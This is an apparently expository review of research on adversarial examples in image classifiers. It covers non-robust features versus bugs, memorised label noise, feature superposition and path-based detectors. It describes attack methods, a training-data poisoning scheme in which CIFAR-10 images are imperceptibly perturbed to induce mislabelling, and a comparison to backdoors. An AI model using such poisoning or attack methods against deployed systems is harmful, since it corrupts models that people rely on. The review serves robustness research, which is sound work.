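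The wrong labels in Wallace's experiment came from a network, so they contained information about what that network had learned. The fixed-target experiment instead assigned labels by a rule that requires no network. A network trained on unperturbed images with those labels would learn to call cats deer. Whatever the new network learned about the true classes must therefore have come through the perturbations.

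Wallace's result shows that learning from wrong labels is not, by itself, evidence of adversarial features. It also leaves open how the information gets from one network to the other. The perturbations might carry patterns that any network would recognise, or they might mark out the first network's decision boundary in enough detail for another network to reconstruct it. Engstrom and colleagues argue against the second possibility by citing Nakkiran's non-transferable examples. The labels on those examples also match the first network's answers, but they do not let a new network recover the first network's boundary.

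### Robust and non-robust features overlap

The relabelling experiment does not show what the faint patterns are. They could be artefacts of the dataset with no connection to the objects, or small parts of recognisable things, such as the texture of a dog's nose. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) found evidence that at least some are parts of recognisable things.

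Researchers trained networks on relabelled images, in which non-robust features predict the label, and tested them on robustified images, in which only robust features should predict it. If the two kinds of feature depended on separate patterns, a network that had learned only non-robust features would score no better than chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 with random targets scored between 21% and 23% on test images reconstructed from robust networks, though leakage could account for some of that. With fixed targets, where leakage should lower the score, the networks scored between 11% and 14%.

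These fixed-target scores are only slightly above the 10% expected by chance. On small versions of images from the nine ImageNet classes, however, the scores were 22% to 24%, about twice the 11% expected by chance. Springer and colleagues conclude that some non-robust features respond to small parts of the same patterns that robust features detect.

This overlap makes it harder to divide a network's features into good and bad ones. A detector for nose texture may be easy to fool and still help the network recognise dogs. Removing it would discard information about the dogs themselves, unlike removing a detector for a watermark or another accidental artefact of the dataset.

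The overlap also complicates the explanation of transfer. Springer and colleagues tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on images reconstructed from other networks. It scored 58.3% on images from another ordinary network and 79.9% on images from a slightly robust one. Networks thus seem more likely to share slightly robust features than the most fragile ones, perhaps because many different fragile details can indicate the same object.

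If so, perturbations made with a slightly robust network should transfer better, and Springer and colleagues found that they did. When they tried to make other networks choose a particular wrong class, perturbations from an ordinary network mostly failed, while those from a network trained to resist perturbations of Euclidean length up to about 1/16 succeeded far more often. The features that best explain transfer may therefore be moderately fragile ones that many networks share and that a large enough perturbation can change.

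## Adversarial examples that contain no useful feature

An attacker who adds a faint deer pattern to a photograph of a cat should fool any network that has learned the pattern. But some adversarial examples fool one network and almost no others. Researchers call the cause a bug, meaning an error that is specific to one trained model and reflects no pattern in the data.

The relabelling experiment showed that at least some adversarial examples contain useful features, but not that all of them do.

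### An attack that fools only one network

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, looked for perturbations without useful features. Ordinary PGD tends to add useful features. For example, aeroplanes usually appear against a blue sky, so the gradient that turns "dog" into "plane" may make the picture bluer, and other networks will respond to the blue as well.

To prevent this, Nakkiran trained ten more networks on CIFAR-10 with the same design as the target network, a ResNet-18, but different random starting weights. The attack then searched for an image x′ that minimised

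L(f, x′, target class) + average of L(fᵢ, x′, true class),

where f is the network under attack and the fᵢ are the ten others. The first term is small when f chooses the target class, and the second is small when the others still give the right answer. Nakkiran tested the results on a newly trained network that had played no part in the attack.

Nakkiran also repeated the fixed-target experiment, in which a new network trains on adversarial images labeled as the next class in the list. The last two columns show how often that network gave real photographs their true label and how often it gave them the next label.

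| Attack | Fools its target | Fools a new network | True label after retraining | Next label after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, max norm 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, max norm 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, Euclidean norm 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, Euclidean norm 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new attack fooled its target network almost as often as PGD did, but its adversarial examples rarely transferred to other networks. The network trained on these examples scored far below the 10% expected by chance because it had learned from the visible content and therefore classified cats as deer.

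The second term in the attack may exaggerate this result. It rewards any change that makes the ten other networks more confident in the true class, so an altered cat may contain extra cat patterns. With fixed targets, those patterns would be labelled "deer" and lower accuracy on the true labels. Random targets largely avoid this problem because the label is then almost unrelated to the true class. Crawford and colleagues found that with random targets, accuracy was 62.0% for PGD images and 11.3%, close to chance, for Nakkiran's. With fixed targets, it was 33.4% and 7.8%. Nakkiran's perturbations therefore contain very little that helps a new network recognise the target class.

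### Black and white images

Nakkiran also constructed a task with no fragile pattern to learn. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 picture and is either all black (every coordinate −1) or all white (+1), with random noise of up to 0.1 in each coordinate. A tenth of the labels are wrong. A linear rule that adds up the coordinates and checks the sign gets the colour of every image right. No perturbation with a max norm below 0.9 can change its answer, because every coordinate starts at least 0.9 from zero.

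Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it gave the assigned label for 99.9% of them, so it had memorised nearly all the wrong labels. A perturbation of 0.01 then changed its answer on almost every test image. The network was still robust after one pass through the training images, before it had fitted the wrong labels.

Memorising wrong labels does such damage because the black images are close together. No two differ by more than 0.2 in any coordinate. About 500 of the roughly 5,000 black training images are labelled "white", and the network answers "white" for nearly all of them. So every black test image lies within 0.2 of a point where the network answers "white". In practice, the answer changed within a twentieth of that distance. Without the pixel noise, all black images would be identical, and no network could give some of them a different label.

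Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, proved a general version for any classifier that fits its training labels perfectly. In a simple case, the data form N equally common clusters of radius ρ, each containing one class, and each training label is wrong with probability η. Given at least

(N/η) · ln(N/δ)

training images, every cluster contains a mislabelled one with probability at least 1 − δ. An attacker with a budget of 2ρ can then cause an error on any input. For the black and white images, N is 2, ρ is 0.1 and η is 0.1, so 106 training images are enough for 99% certainty.

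Similar results hold more widely. *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (2018) argues that with any label noise and a large enough training set, a perfectly fitted classifier misclassifies points in every part of the data. These points resemble the pockets that Szegedy and colleagues imagined. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) proves that such a classifier has a large adversarial error on any data confined to a bounded region.

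Real datasets contain wrong labels as well. Sanyal and colleagues found several in MNIST and CIFAR-10, and adversarially trained networks failed to fit some of them. These networks also failed to fit some unusual images with correct labels, which may partly explain their lower accuracy on clean photographs. But removing the wrong labels was not enough to make a network robust, so memorised noise is only one source of vulnerability.

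The black and white task also exposes a weakness in the formal definition of a non-robust feature. Nakkiran points out that for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data. One example is the sum of the coordinates, with its sign reversed whenever the noise in any coordinate exceeds 0.1. This function predicts the label as well as the plain sum does, but a tiny perturbation reverses it. It therefore meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, although the data contain no fragile pattern.

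### The case that most are features

Engstrom and colleagues accepted Nakkiran's results and replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from features. They also thought the results strengthened the link between features and transfer. When they added Nakkiran's images to their earlier comparison of five architectures, the new point fell on the same trend line.

The main argument for treating adversarial examples as mostly features is that standard attacks don't produce bugs of Nakkiran's kind by default, and Nakkiran had to add a term to the loss to get them. The success of the relabelling experiment is also hard to explain with bugs alone. Other evidence fits both views. Adversarial examples might transfer because networks share flaws rather than useful features. Adversarial training might reduce accuracy on clean images because it removes useful features, or only because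 it constrains the network.

Two more papers support the features view. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* reports that image classifiers are most vulnerable along the same input directions they use to classify. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* extends the relabelling experiment to medical images, but it uses random targets, which could allow some leakage of robust features.

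If perturbations contain features, an attacker can also use them to corrupt training. Nakkiran derives this from the relabelling experiment by renaming the classes. An attacker could imperceptibly perturb every CIFAR-10 training image towards the next class and leave the correct labels in place. Based on the original experiment's figures, a network trained on those images would label real photographs as the previous class 43.7% of the time, mistaking cats for birds and dogs for deer.

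*The Dimpled Manifold Model* disputes the features account altogether. In this model, training first brings the decision boundary close to the images, then adds shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. A small step away from the realistic images can then cross the boundary. The model also offers a different explanation of why a network trained on mislabelled adversarial images can classify most test images correctly.

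### Features tied to one way of training

A pattern that predicts the label in real data can still be of little use to most networks. Li and colleagues found that non-robust features are tied to one way of training. They compare these features to a backdoor, a mark that someone adds to the training images of one class. The mark predicts the label but has nothing to do with the object.

The loss of usefulness varied with the training method. On the non-robust version of CIFAR-10, networks trained with labels reached 91% of the accuracy they got from the original images. Among methods that need no labels, matching different versions of the same picture (contrastive learning) reached 43%, filling in hidden patches 31%, and removing added noise (diffusion) 51%. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of images, training with labels kept 65% of that accuracy and the other methods kept between 7% and 14%.

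The same thing happened in reverse when Li and colleagues extracted non-robust features from a contrastive network. A new contrastive network reached 60.0% accuracy using them, but a network trained with labels reached only 18.7%. So each training method seems to have its own non-robust features.

These features are not bugs in the sense used here, because many separately trained networks share them and they help classify new photographs. A method that doesn't use labels also wouldn't necessarily find a pattern that is useful only for predicting them, so the results don't show that the patterns are absent from the data.

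### Measuring the share of bugs

Crawford and colleagues developed a way to estimate how many adversarial examples are bugs. For each network under attack, they trained four more with the same design but different random starting weights, and averaged their predicted probabilities. They then measured how much a perturbation changed that average, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. They divided this distance by the typical distance between ordinary images of the two classes involved.

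A score near 1 for a cat labelled "deer" means the alteration affects the other networks about as much as replacing a real cat with a real deer would. A score near 0 means it barely affects them, which suggests a bug. The table shows the percentage of successful CIFAR-10 attacks that score below 0.05. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a training method that lowers the worst loss under small changes to the weights.

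| Budget (max norm) | Ordinary training | SAM | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 51.4% | 9.2% | – |
| 3/255 | 32.3% | 8.0% | – |
| 5/255 | 10.4% | 1.8% | 29.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 26.1% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 18.1% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 2.3% |

For the ordinary network, about half the successful attacks at the smallest budget, 1/255, were bugs, and almost none of those at 8/255 were. Attacks at 1/255 often fail, so bugs accounted for only roughly 15% of all test images at that budget. That share rose to roughly 30% at 3/255 before it fell.

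The 0.1% figure applies only to the adversarial examples that PGD finds. With the same budget of 8/255, Nakkiran's attack found a non-transferring example for nearly every image. PGD follows the steepest gradient, which usually leads to a feature once the budget is large enough to alter one, but an attacker can still search for a bug deliberately.

Bugs are also easier to disrupt with random changes to the image. Crawford and colleagues altered adversarial images with the same random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes that they had used in training. The network still gave PGD images the attacker's label 95.1% of the time. It gave images made by Nakkiran's method the attacker's label only 3.9% of the time, and returned to the correct label for 85.7% of them. The images weren't made to withstand these changes, so the test doesn't measure how well the changes would work as a defence.

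The loss around bugs has a narrow, steep-sided minimum, which may explain both their fragility and the effect of SAM. SAM greatly reduced the share of bugs but did not make features harder to alter. The average perturbation needed to alter a feature was 0.013 in the max norm with or without SAM, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training.

The cut-off between the two kinds is partly arbitrary, and Crawford and colleagues expect them to lie on a continuum. At 1/255, the share of bugs in the ordinary network rises from 23.1% to 64.3% as the cut-off moves from 0.01 to 0.10. The method also relies on transfer as a sign of useful features. Networks trained on the same images could memorise the same wrong labels, and the method would then count a shared flaw as a feature.

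The opposite mistake is also possible, because different networks can respond differently to real patterns. *Natural Jammers* reports that, for the convolutional networks tested, about 4% to 5% of ImageNet's unaltered validation images mislead an ordinary network but not a robust one. These images differ greatly between architectures, and the overlap is usually below 15%. For one network, cropping 2% from the edges removed 738 of the 2,140 affected images from the set and added 873 others. So an error can be specific to one model and sensitive to cropping even when no attacker has searched for a bug. However, some of these disagreements may just be chance differences between two imperfect networks.

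### What each kind implies about the mechanism

A feature-based error uses a detector that works on ordinary data, so high test accuracy is real evidence that the detector helps.

A bug may come from a part of the learned function that test inputs never reached. Sanyal and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a classifier is right everywhere except at the exact mislabelled images in its training set. A new photograph will almost never match one of those images exactly, so the classifier would get a perfect score on any ordinary test set of realistic size. An attacker can still cause an error by changing a photograph into one of those images, if the perturbation budget allows it.

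The theorem of Melamed and colleagues gives a less artificial case. In the directions perpendicular to the subspace that contains the training data, the weights keep their random starting values. Test images from the same subspace don't reveal those weights, because they contribute nothing to any unit's total. Yet the score can be steep in those directions. If k of the m hidden units are on and ℓ of the d input dimensions are unused, the length of the gradient in the unused directions is, with high probability, at least

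√(kℓ / 2md).

If half the hidden units are on and the data has CIFAR-10's dimensions (2,856 of 3,072 unused, ignoring the last 5% of the variance), the score initially changes by about 0.48 for each unit of distance. For comparison, an image with coordinates of about 1 has a length of about 55. The proof that a small perturbation changes the answer requires many more unused dimensions than hidden units, so with these dimensions it would cover a network of only about eight hidden units.

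Real attacks seem to produce images outside the range of realistic ones. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) finds that regular adversarial examples lie outside this range, while those constrained to stay inside it are essentially ordinary test errors. But an example outside the range isn't necessarily a bug, since most PGD images at the usual budget contain features that other networks recognise.

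A bug can also involve familiar units. In the proof by Melamed and colleagues, the perturbation changes the answer by raising the output of units that were already on for the clean input and count against its class. Those units also contribute to correct answers on test images. Only the direction of the input change is new, and the weights that respond to it are still at their random starting values.

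## Interference between features that share dimensions

A more recent explanation than the linear and non-robust features explanations concerns how a network stores what it has learned. It starts from a hypothesis in interpretability research that an internal feature, such as the presence of fur in a picture, corresponds to a direction in a layer's activations. A layer with m units can have at most m directions at right angles to one another. If it stores more than m internal features, some of their directions must overlap, and an attacker may be able to change one feature by changing others that overlap with it.

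### Superposition and interference

Researchers call this kind of storage superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it in small networks whose features they knew in advance. Let vᵢ be the direction of feature i, with length 1, and let aᵢ be how active the feature is. The layer's activations are then h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, and a later layer can read feature j by taking the dot product with vⱼ:

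vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), where the sum runs over all the other features.

The first term is feature j's own activation. The rest is interference, to which every other active feature contributes its activation times its overlap with feature j.

Interference is usually small on ordinary inputs because most features are inactive. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compress five features into two numbers and reconstruct them. When all the features were usually active, the network stored the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. A ReLU at the output removed much of the interference. Larger layers can fit far more features in nearly perpendicular directions, because the number of such directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

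An attacker can exploit this interference by slightly activating many features whose overlaps all push the target feature the same way. Elhage and colleagues tested perturbations up to a tenth of the average input's length and found that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. More data would not necessarily help, since superposition can be the best solution for such a network even with unlimited data. Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to guess how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

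### Three directions in two dimensions

Suppose a network stores the evidence for three classes, a₁, a₂ and a₃, in two dimensions and chooses the class with the largest readout. The correct answer is the class with the most evidence. If the three features are equally important and equally sparse, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, in which every pair of directions has an overlap of −½. The first readout is then a₁ − ½a₂ − ½a₃, and the difference between the first two is 1.5(a₁ − a₂). The other pairs follow the same pattern, so interference changes the readouts but not their order, and it can't cause a wrong answer here.

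Unequal overlaps can. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, discuss an arrangement with v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1) and v₃ = (0.71, −0.71). The three readouts are

z₁ = a₁ + 0.71a₃, z₂ = a₂ − 0.71a₃, z₃ = a₃ + 0.71a₁ − 0.71a₂.

| Evidence (a₁, a₂, a₃) | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ | Network's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
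| (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.14 | class 2 | class 2 |
| (0.6, 0.8, 0.2) | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.06 | **class 1** | class 2 |

The attacker has changed only the evidence for class 3, which is still the weakest class. But v₃ overlaps positively with v₁ and negatively with v₂, so the change raises the readout for class 1 and lowers the readout for class 2. If v₃ were (0.71, 0.71), the same change would raise both equally and not affect the choice between classes 1 and 2.

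### One formula and a known correct answer

Stevinson and colleagues trained networks on a larger version of this task. The input consists of k groups of numbers, one group per class, and the correct answer is the class whose group has the largest sum. The network has two linear layers,

h = Wₑx and z = W_d h,

where h has m dimensions, fewer than the number of classes. The networks were more than 95% accurate.

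The network has no ReLU units to switch on or off, so it applies the same linear map, W_dWₑ, to clean and adversarial inputs. This is the strictest sense of "the same mechanism" that still allows different answers. The logistic regression model that told 3s from 7s also applied one formula to every input, but in that experiment the researchers assumed that the altered digits kept their labels. Stevinson and colleagues instead recomputed the sums after each attack and counted it as a success only if the network's answer changed while the correct answer stayed the same.

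They also derived the best perturbation. To move the answer from class s to class t, an attacker must raise z_t − z_s = (w_t − w_s)·h, where w_c is the row of W_d that reads class c. A perturbation δ changes h by Wₑδ, so it changes the difference by

(w_t − w_s)·Wₑδ = g·δ, where g = Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, g·δ is at most ‖g‖‖δ‖, and it reaches that value when δ points in the same direction as g. If the Euclidean norm of δ can be at most ε, the perturbation that maximizes g·δ is therefore δ = εg/‖g‖.

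This is the dot-product argument of the linear explanation, but it also shows where the sensitive directions come from. The entry of g for input coordinate i is vᵢ·(w_t − w_s), where vᵢ is the direction in which the network stores that coordinate. The trained networks stored all the coordinates in a group in nearly the same direction, and read the class along that direction too. The best attack therefore changes each group in proportion to its overlap with w_t − w_s, even if the group belongs to neither class s nor class t. In the three-class example, the best attack from class 2 to class 1 changes the evidence for classes 1, 2 and 3 in the proportions 1, −1 and 1.41, so the evidence for class 3 changes most.

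The perturbations that PGD found closely matched this formula. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The perturbations' average similarity to the formula was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten, and 0.92 for 90 classes in thirty, compared with zero for random directions. Adding a ReLU to the output made no difference in the two larger networks. Perturbations from Square Attack, which searches without gradients, had a similarity of 0.55 on the largest network.

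High similarity is weaker evidence for superposition than it looks, because a gradient attack on any linear network will roughly follow g. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) also note in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that the formula alone doesn't establish that superposition causes the vulnerability. The control experiments are more informative. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples at any budget tested. Any perturbation that changed the network's answer also changed the correct answer.

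Another experiment varied the number of classes relative to the number of dimensions. At an attack budget of 0.2, accuracy was 11.1% for eight classes in two dimensions but 87.2% for ten classes in five dimensions, so the number of classes alone does not explain the loss of accuracy. When Stevinson and colleagues forced one class's direction to stay perpendicular to all the others, attacks between the other classes did not affect its inputs.

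### Transfer between similar arrangements

If one network's directions are a rotated copy of another's, the two networks have the same overlaps and the same best attack. Let Q be the rotation. Since QᵀQ is the identity,

(QWₑ)ᵀQ(w_t − w_s) = Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s).

Stevinson and colleagues found that whether separately trained networks arrive at similar arrangements of features depends on correlations in the data. Networks tend to put features that are often active together at right angles, where they do not interfere, so stronger correlations leave fewer possible arrangements.

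| Correlation between classes in the data | Similarity of arrangements (six classes, two dimensions) | Attacks that transfer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 5% |
| Classes active in pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| Neighbouring classes in a ring often active together | 0.92 | 98% |

The networks in the first row had learned the same task from the same kind of data, yet attacks on one rarely worked on another. For attacks to transfer, the networks had to both rely on the same informative inputs and arrange them similarly.

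In this task, the group sums always give the correct answer, so a network doesn't need fragile patterns. Attacks still transferred almost every time when the networks' feature arrangements matched. This makes it harder to treat transfer as a sign of useful features, as Crawford and colleagues do in their method for counting bugs.

### Image classifiers with a narrow layer

To test the idea on photographs, Stevinson and colleagues used vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process the patches together. They inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores, so that all the scores depended on a few numbers. For each successful attack from class s to class t, they compared two lists with one entry per class c:

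- the overlap w_c·(w_t − w_s), which depends only on the last layer's weights, and
- the estimated effect of the perturbation on the score for class c, calculated from that score's gradient with respect to the pixels.

They left out classes s and t because an attack affects those by design. In one example, an attack that changed the classification from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as predicted from the overlaps. The table shows the average correlation between the two lists at a budget of 2/255.

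| Dimensions per class | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

These correlations show that the overlaps predict an attack's side effects on other classes, but not that the overlaps made the attack possible. When ten scores depend on only two numbers, any push towards one class has to move the other scores too, in a pattern largely fixed by the weights.

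In the same networks, overlap in the last layer can explain only part of the vulnerability to attack. As the narrow layer grew from two dimensions to ten on CIFAR-10, the average overlap between classes fell from 0.61 to 0.12. Accuracy on clean images rose from 57.6% to 89.1%, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Accuracy on corrupted images, such as blurred or noisy ones, rose along with clean accuracy, and Stevinson and colleagues conclude that adversarial vulnerability is not just a lack of capacity. But removing most of the overlap in the last layer also did little for adversarial robustness, so the wider network's vulnerability must have come largely from somewhere else, possibly from overlaps in earlier layers, which this experiment did not measure.

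Features can also share dimensions in a network without a deliberately narrow layer. Stevinson and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 transformer with increasingly strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The number of dimensions that held 95% of the variance in its activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Some standard classifiers already have fewer dimensions than classes. ResNet-18, for example, computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 numbers.

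### Changing superposition and changing robustness

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples and may be the main one. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. They controlled the amount of superposition indirectly, by varying how sparse the features were. Networks trained on sparser features stored more features per dimension and were generally more vulnerable to adversarial examples. Vulnerability dipped when the features settled into opposite pairs, with each feature overlapping only one other.

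In a test of the reverse effect, adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension at a given sparsity. The resulting networks were often more robust than their feature counts would predict, which suggests that the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

Varying sparsity is an imperfect intervention because it also changes the inputs used to measure robustness. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should work against their result, since sparser inputs leave fewer output ReLUs active for an attack to exploit.

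Nobody knows the true features of a full-sized classifier, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to study ResNet-18. An SAE is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and reconstructs each set of activations from a few of them. With the same number of directions per reconstruction, SAEs made smaller errors on more robust versions of ResNet-18, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. Shi and colleagues object that other differences between the networks might explain the smaller errors. Gorton and Lewis also could not change superposition in ResNet-18, so they could not test whether changing it would make the network more robust.

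### Do robust networks store fewer features?

If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that it does so only in some networks. They measured each SAE feature's share pᵢ of the total activation over many inputs and calculated an effective number of features,

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

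Four equally active features give F = 4. If one feature accounts for 97% of the activation and three others for 1% each, F is about 1.2. Superposition is F divided by the number of units in the layer. In small networks with known features, this estimate correlated with the reference value at 0.94.

Adversarial training as much as doubled the effective number of features in networks trained to distinguish two classes, but cut it by up to 60% in networks trained to distinguish ten. Single-layer networks with 8 hidden units lost features, while those with 512 gained them even on ten-class tasks. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number of features fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deep layers. Bereska and colleagues suggest that networks with spare capacity add features for defence, while networks without it have to discard some.

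This could reconcile their ResNet-18 result with Gorton and Lewis's, since ImageNet has 1,000 classes and leaves the same architecture less spare capacity than CIFAR-10 does. But the two studies used different measures, and both depend on how well the SAEs recover the features. A higher count doesn't necessarily mean more harmful interference either, because F doesn't measure how the directions overlap. The results refute the prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition, but they don't show whether interference causes errors.

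In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) examined which features a network drops when it stores fewer. In the same kind of small network that Gorton and Lewis used, adversarial training reduced the number of stored features at each of four sparsity levels. Elimadi then built a dataset with 30 strong features, scaled up by a factor of 6 to represent robust features, and 70 weak ones, scaled down to 0.2 to represent non-robust features. At every sparsity level, the adversarially trained network dropped all 70 weak features and kept all 30 strong ones. The ordinary network kept all 100 at the two sparsest levels.

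The experiment's design accounts for much of the clean split. By a rough calculation, the attack budget was at least five times the largest value a weak feature could take, so an attacker could erase any weak feature or make one appear. Elimadi also chose sparsity levels at which the two kinds of training gave different results, and the networks reconstructed their inputs instead of classifying them.

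*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) found a similar reduction in the language model GPT-2 small. Elimadi trained the model further, once with attacks on its token embeddings and once without. Both versions still named the recipient in a sentence about giving with over 99% accuracy. The robust version, trained with attacks, had 1,196 SAE features active on that task, compared with 1,612 for the ordinary version. Fewer features did not always mean a smaller circuit. Reproducing 70% of the behaviour took about 1,000 connections in the robust version and 512 in the ordinary one, but reproducing 95% took 2,000 and 16,000 respectively.

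### How interference fits with the other explanations

Stevinson and colleagues present their account as a refinement of the linear explanation. The two accounts are compatible in the two-layer network, where interference explains the values in g.

The interference account is harder to reconcile with the non-robust features explanation, which treats fragility as a property of a pattern in the data, for a given perturbation budget. In Stevinson and colleagues' account, the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with those that determine the output. Elimadi's result suggests one way to combine the two explanations. Fragile patterns may take up space in the network, so a network that stops using them has fewer features to fit in. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations in the relabelling experiment contain interfering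 combinations of features that are useful in themselves.

Adversarial examples can occur without superposition. The logistic regression model had no hidden layer in which to store features, yet FGSM still made it misclassify inputs. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient, and the equilateral triangle shows that this depends on how the features are arranged. Their evidence comes from small networks deliberately given too few dimensions. Shi and colleagues consider it unresolved how often interference causes adversarial examples in ordinary deep networks.

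When interference is responsible, an adversarial input can use familiar features and readouts but activate an unusual combination of features. Gorton and Lewis found some evidence of this in ResNet-18. In the last of its four main stages, an average of 126 SAE features were active on clean images and 351 on images altered by PGD. Images altered by FGSM activated only 128, so checking for a large increase would miss some attacks. An SAE might also need extra features to describe any unfamiliar input, adversarial or not, and Gorton and Lewis reported no comparison with random noise.

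## Whether adversarial inputs take a different path through the network

Under the explanations so far, a network can reach a wrong answer through much the same processing as a right one. Researchers who directly compare how networks process adversarial and ordinary images find differences, often large enough to tell the two apart without knowing the correct answers. The best-developed comparison uses effective paths, which are the neurons and connections that contribute most to the predicted class.

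### Tracing a path back from the answer

Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, took the idea from software engineering, where programmers record which sequences of instructions a program runs most often. They start at the last layer, with the unit for the predicted class. Its score s is a sum of products nₖwₖ, each an incoming activation times a weight. They rank the products and keep the smallest set K that satisfies

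Σ nₖwₖ ≥ θs, where the sum runs over the connections in K.

Qiu and colleagues set θ to 0.5. If a score of 6 comes from products of 2.5, 1.5, 1, 0.6 and 0.4, the two largest add up to 4, which is more than half the score, so those two connections join the path, along with the units they come from. They then repeat the step for each of those units, layer by layer, until they reach the image.

A path lists its connections but not how much each one contributes, so paths are easy to merge. For each class, Qiu and colleagues merged the paths of all the training images that the network classified correctly. The resulting class path contains every connection that was in at least one of those images' paths. In LeNet, the class paths of two different digits overlapped by about 50% on average. The digit 1 overlapped least with the others, at about 35%, while 5 and 8 overlapped by 60%.

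To check a new image, they compare its path with the class path for the label the network gave it. If S is the set of connections in the image's path and S_c the set in the class path, the similarity is

|S ∩ S_c| / |S|,

the share of the image's path that lies within the class path. For ordinary test digits, the similarity was almost always 1. For most adversarial digits it was lower, so their paths included connections that were not in the path of any correctly classified training image with that label.

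### How well paths separate the two kinds of image

In larger networks, Qiu and colleagues calculated the similarity for each layer separately. They also traced a path back from the runner-up, the class with the second-highest score. Adversarial images matched their runner-up's class path better than ordinary images did, because the runner-up is often the original, correct class. The detector combines these similarities into one number, which is lower when an image matches its predicted class's path less well and its runner-up's path better. It flags an image if this number is below a threshold.

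The usual measure of such a detector is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen adversarial image a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Network | Images | AUC for most attacks |
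|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST digits | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet photographs | 0.85 to 0.86 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet photographs | 0.88 to 0.89 |

The basic iterative method, an attack that repeats small FGSM steps much as PGD does, was harder to detect, with an AUC of 0.82. Attacks that aimed for a particular wrong class were easier to detect, probably because they need larger perturbations. For one of these, the AUC on AlexNet was 0.94. The detector also worked on kinds of attack that Qiu and colleagues had not used to fit it.

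However, it also flagged about 94% of random-noise images on LeNet. A low similarity is therefore a sign that an image is unfamiliar, whether or not anyone has tampered with it.

This early work tested networks that are now old, and its ImageNet tests used only one photograph per class. The detection scores alone do not establish Qiu and colleagues' conclusion that attacks fool a network by activating paths that are normally inactive.

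### What changes because the answer changes

An effective path starts at the predicted class, so if an attack changes the answer from "cat" to "deer", the clean and altered images must have different paths, even if every activation before the last layer is almost the same.

*Ptolemy* (Gan, Qiu and colleagues, 2020) reports how much the paths of different classes overlap. The average was 36% for AlexNet on ImageNet and 61% for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. A low overlap between a clean image of a cat and its altered version would therefore be weak evidence of unusual processing, since unaltered images of a cat and a deer would also tend to have different paths.

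Qiu and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing the altered cat's path with those of ordinary deer. The method does not force these paths to differ, so their result is evidence that the network does not process an altered cat exactly as it processes a deer.

Under the non-robust features account, an adversarial input's path to the wrong label could contain both familiar and unfamiliar connections. An attacker who adds a faint deer pattern to an image of a cat leaves most of the cat in place. The network should respond to the deer pattern as usual, but it should also respond to the cat's ears and lack the usual response to antlers. The runner-up result is consistent with this, because it suggests that much of the support for "cat" survives the attack.

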